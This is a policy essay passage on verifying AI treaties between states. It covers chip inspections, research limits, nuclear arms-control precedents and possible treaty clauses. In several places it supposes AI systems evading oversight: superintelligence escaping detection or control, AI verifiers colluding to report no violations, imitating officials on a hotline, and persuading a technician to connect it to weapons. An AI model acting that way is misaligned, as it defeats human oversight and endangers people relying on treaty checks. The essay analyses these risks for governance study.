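Inspectors who arrive at short notice can compare serial numbers with the register and look for altered equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Cameras and guarded exits could cover the time between visits. None of this helps if inspectors don't know which building to visit or a government won't let them in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever demanded one.

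Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that cameras would miss, such as an order to keep a second set of records. Treaty members could offer informants money and asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A taboo would help, because engineers who think a project is shameful have more reason to report it. But a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their relatives, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence of compliance.

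### Why research is harder to check

The draft treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, which is hard to detect because ideas leave little physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects, while known AI companies would register their research plans and accept resident auditors, similar to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether the code broke the rules. Both governments would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the AI or tricked it.

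Scher's most promising idea is for inspectors to check whether training on large clusters used any method that was unknown when the treaty began. Many methods work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want to try its discoveries on a large cluster, and most large clusters would be under inspection. A team with its own large hidden cluster would escape this check.

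Scher, who is also the lead author of the draft treaty, concedes that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, and the draft would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative.

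Probably tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, which is few enough for governments to track. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer who might reveal it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how well governments could verify limits on research.

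### How inspections expose secrets

Governments often refuse inspections even when they have nothing illegal to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections thorough enough to deter cheating may also show a rival how to win a war. A deal is possible only if some level of access deters cheating without giving a rival that advantage.

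Their model shows why monitoring must be closer when successful cheating would bring a large gain. Suppose a secret attempt to arm has a one in ten chance of succeeding in any period, and success would be worth five times the deal's benefits to the cheat. If trying costs nothing, inspectors need at least a 44% chance of catching an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. If success is worth nine times the deal's benefits, they need at least an 89% chance. Governments that expected superintelligence to bring them dominance would therefore have to demand very intrusive inspections.

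Disputes over inspections can contribute to war, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also protected him from assassination, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended its programmes. The United States took this as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. The inspectors had reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

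An AI treaty would create a similar danger, because inspectors would see the mix of military and commercial secrets that Vaynman and Volpe warn about. A complete register of chip locations would also be a list of targets for anyone wanting to sabotage a rival's AI.

Better design can sometimes ease the problem. The Americans first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the 1987 missile treaty, then realised that they couldn't accept these themselves. They settled for much narrower checks, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a comparable method for data centres. Inspectors would keep a coded fingerprint of all data going in and out, and the owner would later show that its declared work matched the fingerprint. This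 could reveal undeclared work at a known site, but it couldn't reveal the existence of an undeclared site.

### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests broke down over inspections. Seismometers could detect large underground explosions from far away but could not always tell smaller ones from earthquakes. Scientists from both sides had concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could identify 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the United States reduced its demand from 20 visits a year to between eight and ten. By early 1963 it was asking for seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev offered three.

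A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made matters worse. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two informal conversations, held without an interpreter in late 1962, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets thought Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev accepted the supposed offer, but Kennedy told him there was no such offer. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his own offer and refused all inspections, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

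Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was in "a relatively weak position". This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, but secrecy wasn't the only obstacle. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons, and inspections would not have changed that. Some of the technical doubts also came from American data from 1959, later found to be wrong, which suggested that telling tests from earthquakes was harder than the experts had thought.

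### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the dispute to show that science doesn't determine how much verification is enough. Seismologists could estimate the chance of missing a test, but politicians had to decide how high a chance to accept. Daley argues that this problem would be worse for AI, because improving one part of verification can worsen another.

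As a test case, Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China warn each other before any training run above a certain size. Neither has to stop training, but undeclared runs are forbidden. Laboratories keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint office compares them with chip inventories and can ask for access if something looks wrong. Daley assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to give warning.

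Better AI analysis could help the joint office detect hidden runs, but it could also use the records to work out how a laboratory organises its research or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. It could even extract new secrets from old records years later. Each government might therefore hand over less data. Opponents of the agreement could then point to the gaps and demand stricter checks, which would make both governments more worried about spying.

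Daley's argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on an AI agreement, and better technology has sometimes had the opposite effect. Spy satellites made the 1972 missile limits possible because neither side had to let inspectors in. Daley doesn't claim the cycle is inevitable, and suggests slowing it with monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond compliance. The inspected country should be able to check what inspectors have collected and kept. Daley also wants scientists from both countries to test methods together before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists did this for the later ban on all nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

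### How chips compare with nuclear material

Coe and Vaynman point out that it is easier to check whether a country is producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, than whether it is turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, while the material can be made into weapons quickly on a military base. Chips are also made in a few enormous factories, but a finished chip can be used for forbidden work in any building with enough electricity.

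Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of declared material, install cameras and take environmental samples. The accounts and cameras would also work for chips, but the samples would not, because chips leave no radioactive dust. A country also has to process uranium before using it in a bomb, whereas it could quickly switch chips from serving customers to training a forbidden model.

A data center's power use is harder to monitor and interpret than the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test. Seismometers in other countries can record the waves, but getting detailed electricity records usually requires the host government's help. The waves also indicate roughly how large the explosion was, while electricity records show how much power a data center uses but not what it is computing.

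### What would defeat these methods

More efficient algorithms are the most predictable threat to verification. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will need only about 100 in just over four years. Satellites can find a site that holds 10,000 chips, but 100 would fit in a shipping container.

Distributed training would let a violator spread a training run across many small sites, none of which would look suspicious on its own. It would also make limits on data links inside known data centres less effective. If developers learned to train powerful models on ordinary gaming chips, tracking specialised AI chips would no longer be enough.

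Scher and Thiergart designed their methods to catch people who cheat, and don't expect them to stop a superintelligent AI from evading detection. Even a less capable AI might help a government find weaknesses in the monitoring equipment or design a secret chip factory. The parties could respond by lowering the limits and inspecting smaller sites, but each reduction would subject more buildings to inspection and expose more secrets.

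## What a treaty between states that already have superintelligence would contain

Suppose governments never agree to ban superintelligence, or the ban fails, and the United States and China each build a system they believe they control. A treaty between them would have to govern how each side used its system, because it would be too late to forbid building one. Such a treaty would be much closer than a ban to the nuclear taboo, which is against using nuclear weapons.

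Superintelligence would still be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Someone who steals a bomb design also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone who stole a superintelligence's files could run them on any large enough collection of AI chips. A superintelligence could also improve faster than inspectors could work. New START allowed the United States and Russia each 18 inspections a year, about one every three weeks. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, more than six months of progress at today's pace would happen between inspections.

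### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The treaty would need to do less if nuclear weapons still protected each side. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if a country with advanced AI still can't destroy a rival's nuclear forces, winning the AI race won't let it rule the world. If it can destroy them, they argue, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because threatened states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

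Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are less sure. Nuclear weapons are a 1940s technology, and nobody can hack them directly because they aren't networked, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be more vulnerable. Seawater also limits how far the sound of a submarine's engine carries.

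James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more confident that deterrence would survive. He argues that the effects of a cyberattack on a country's launch communications would wear off, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which size and skill decide, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side with weaker AI could therefore prevail in a crisis if it cared more about the outcome. If he is right, two states with unequal superintelligence would still have reason to bargain.

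But governments might take dangerous steps to keep their deterrent. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States could let more people order a launch, in case AI-guided drones killed the president. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that fired unless someone sent a coded signal at regular intervals. A weak state could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Russia has already reacted in a similar way on a smaller scale. Fearon notes that it developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A treaty would be useful even if a disarming strike remained impossible, because fear of such a strike could make accidental nuclear war more likely.

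Goldstein and Salib expect that if nuclear deterrence holds, a state that alone has advanced AI will fight more proxy wars. For example, the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. This suggests that countries without nuclear weapons would be the most exposed to a state with superintelligence, and that the treaty should protect them too.

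### Which clauses exist and which are inferences

Few writers have tried to draft a treaty between states that already have superintelligence. Some of the clauses it would need come from proposals for weaker AI, and others are inferences from nuclear agreements.

| Clause | Nearest nuclear precedent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to disable another state's nuclear forces or government | India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities (1988) | Partly proposed: researchers want to stop AI from doing this without human orders |
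| Humans decide on nuclear use and major military action | US-China understanding in Lima (2024) | Proposed for today's AI |
| Limits on further self-improvement | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Proposed in outline, as balanced growth |
| Secure model weights, and no transfer | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), in which nuclear powers promised not to hand over weapons | Inferred |
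| Immediate notice of a loss of control, and help with shutdown | Conventions on nuclear accidents (1986) | Hotline proposed, help inferred |
| A share of the benefits for each party | Help with civilian nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Proposed |
| Withdrawal only after notice, with limits still in force | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, with six months' notice | Inferred |

### Rules on use

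Two researchers in a long-running US-China dialogue published proposals on military AI in September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own or deciding to use nuclear weapons. Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

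These rules would still let a general order the attack. That might be the greater danger between states with superintelligence, so their treaty would have to forbid the attack itself, whoever ordered it. In a modest version of this rule, India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. A similar list in an AI treaty would be less useful, because no government would reveal where its missile submarines are.

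A ban on using AI to overthrow a government would be harder to enforce. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can stay covert, which makes it hard to threaten punishment. A superintelligence that turned a country's voters or officials against their government might leave even less evidence.

Human authority would also become harder to maintain. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that another country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. If both sides had superintelligence, a side that waited for a human decision could lose valuable time, so each would want proof that the other was waiting too. The treaty might also have to guarantee people a minimum time to decide, so that human approval didn't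 become a formality.

### Rules on growth, copying and accidents

Without limits on how fast each side's AI improved, one side might soon become strong enough to ignore the treaty. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that the two powers grow in proportion to each other. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate. This could work if each side could see what the other had, if no single act of cheating could be decisive, and if both cared enough about future cooperation. The paper compares the idea to the SALT and START treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty deliberately kept both superpowers vulnerable, and the paper suggests that AI powers might likewise stay open to sabotage, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

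The condition about decisive cheating is the most doubtful. A country that secretly built fifty extra missiles in 1975 gained very little, but a secret improvement to a superintelligence might help the system find further improvements before the other side noticed.

Each state would also have to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner might not notice the theft. Fearon argues that the United States and China have a reason to cooperate here, because both would suffer if terrorists used advanced AI to make biological or chemical weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to help Russia secure its nuclear weapons and materials. Rivals could similarly share security methods, although helping to protect a system would also teach them something about how to break into it.

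The treaty's rules on accidents would have two good precedents. Since 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have been required to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The second precedent followed the Chernobyl accident in 1986, when the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. Within months, governments adopted one convention that requires states to report such accidents and another on helping each other respond.

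Jiang's proposed military hotline would let a government explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. If a government lost control of a superintelligence, an explanation would not be enough, because other countries might have to shut down data centres or cut network links, and they would need to know how the system worked. The government would be reluctant to reveal this when it was weakest, so the others should promise in advance not to exploit the emergency. Governments should also expect an escaped superintelligence to imitate officials on the hotline, so the safest channel might be in-person meetings between people who already know each other.

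### Benefits and withdrawal

Forethought uses an example to show why rivals might agree to share what superintelligence produces. The United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage and ending up with 10,000 units, while the loser falls to 1. The example assumes that a tenfold gain is equally valuable whether a country starts with 10 units or 1,000. Each country would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give each 5,000. Both would prefer the split as long as neither thought its chance of winning was above about 92%.

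This depends heavily on what leaders want. A president who mainly cares about outranking China would value an even split much less. But if leaders care about the amount they get, the example shows how a benefits clause could keep the weaker party in the treaty, since it would lose far more by leaving than it could expect to win. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly wants states that comply with AI safety standards to get early access to AI's commercial benefits. To avoid conflict with the ban on transfers, the parties could share medicines, energy or income, but not the models themselves.

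Ordinary withdrawal rules would be far too slow. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and left six months later. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, six months would bring five years of progress at today's pace. Notice would therefore protect the other side only if inspections and the limits on self-improvement continued until the last day. Forethought suggests giving such deals an expiry date or limiting them to certain resources. An expiry date might help because a government that disliked the terms could wait to renegotiate them instead of breaking the treaty.

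### An early attempt at a text

Carayannis and Draper (2022) proposed a much broader treaty in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*. It would commit states not to declare or fight wars against each other, especially nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber wars, or wars fought with the help of superintelligence. An optional protocol would cover civil wars. Complaints would go to the United Nations, and the treaty would take effect once 40 countries had ratified it. A companion convention of 15 articles, modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention, would ban cyberweapons and "artificial superintelligence weapons".

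The hope that states would sign rests on research into why Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Officials in both countries had practical reasons, but they also cared about world opinion and about being seen as civilised. This is a reasonable argument that states might sign. It is less clear what the peace treaty would add to the UN Charter, which already requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force. The companion convention would ban superintelligence weapons but not superintelligence itself, though a system that can run a hospital can probably also plan a war. The Biological Weapons Convention is also a worrying model, because the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

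Carayannis and Draper also hope that a treaty would influence the superintelligence itself. It would show the system that people value peace, which might make the system hesitate if a politician ordered it to conquer the world. They suggest inviting a young superintelligence to sign as a gesture of goodwill. But a signature would reassure people only if they already knew that the system kept its promises.

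### Promising for a system nobody fully understands

A government can promise that its army won't cross a border because soldiers mostly follow orders, but it can't promise the same for a superintelligence if it doesn't know what the system will do in a new situation. Sisson and Jiang's proposals respond to a version of this problem in today's AI, which might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. A country attacked by such a system might be unable to tell whether its rival had intended the attack.

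One solution is for governments to promise only what they can control. A government can only predict that its AI will never attack another country's missiles, but it can promise to keep the AI disconnected from its own weapons, which inspectors could partly check. Fearon's advice to keep nuclear command systems off outside networks would help, since each country could follow it without trusting anyone. Such rules would be less effective against a superintelligence that could persuade a technician to connect it to the weapons.

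The system might also belong to a company. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If China would blame the US government for what an American company's AI did, the government would need enough authority over the company to make promises on its behalf.

### Whether AI could verify a treaty that binds it

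Human inspectors could not keep up with a superintelligence, so they would probably need AI to help them. Forethought suggests that AI could check compliance without passing on secrets, which could ease the usual conflict between inspections and military secrecy. States might also build AI systems that enforce the treaty against the states that built them.

An AI system used to verify compliance might be easy to fool if it were less capable than the system it checked. An equally capable verifier would itself be a superintelligence that somebody had to verify. If the United States built it, China would suspect that it was secretly loyal to the United States. The two countries could train it together on hardware both had inspected, but neither could be sure that the other's engineers, or the AI systems helping them, hadn't sabotaged it. Two superintelligences might also find that they had more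 in common with each other than with the governments they worked for, and agree to report no violations.

Relying on AI as the only check would therefore be risky. The parties could use it to analyse evidence while people kept counting chips and measuring power use, which are cruder methods but harder to dispute. Baker (2023) concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification was. The preparation would include an incomplete system of inspections, with legal powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. Baker mainly had in mind AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. A superintelligence that learned to run on far fewer would undermine that conclusion, but states that already had inspectors in each other's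 data centres would still be much better off than states starting from nothing.

### Whether parity could last

The case for sharing benefits gets weaker as one side pulls ahead. In Forethought's example, if the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would refuse any deal that gave it less than about 9,120 of the 10,000 units. China would accept almost anything, but could do little to make the United States honour the deal later. A reader of Forethought's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, similarly objected that stronger parties have often broken agreements once they could.

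Parity might last longer than this suggests. Both countries would have superintelligence to help them catch up, and spies on both sides would steal ideas. Fearon's argument also implies that equality in AI matters less if nuclear deterrence survives, because the state that fell behind would still be very dangerous to attack. It might then be a mistake to combine such a treaty with nuclear disarmament, since the weaker side's nuclear weapons could be what made the stronger side comply.

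### Why some authors want agreement first

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China should agree in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever wins the race to build it. Both have reason to agree beforehand because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has a reason to share. The same applies within a country. Almost everyone would now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but rules against this will be harder to pass once people can see who might gain that power.

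A separate note from Forethought proposes holding the talks just before AI progress accelerates rapidly. Once experts judged that this was about to happen, the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for a month and hold a convention. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. They would discuss limits on further AI development, who should have superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction and newly valuable resources, such as solar power in space. The aim is to negotiate before one country is far stronger than the rest, while rivals can still threaten to steal its models, withhold equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. The superpowers spent five years negotiating a partial nuclear test ban, so diplomats would have to write most of the text before the month began.

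The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called "Plan A", in which the United States and China act to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal that bans runaway self-improvement and keeps the process reversible while researchers work out how to control AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would advance slowly towards superintelligence under the deal. By the time the companies reached it, their governments would have had years of practice with inspections, and a treaty between states with superintelligence would extend one they already trusted.

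Scher and colleagues want an agreement before anyone builds superintelligence, mainly because the first one might escape, leaving no government able to keep its side of a bargain. They also acknowledge that their ban could backfire. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to choose between trusting the ban and building superintelligence themselves.

If two states had superintelligence and were roughly equal, neither would know which of them would come out ahead, so both would still have something to gain from a treaty. Fear of a single winner is therefore a weaker reason to think a treaty would come too late at that point. The two states would probably have much less time to negotiate it, though.
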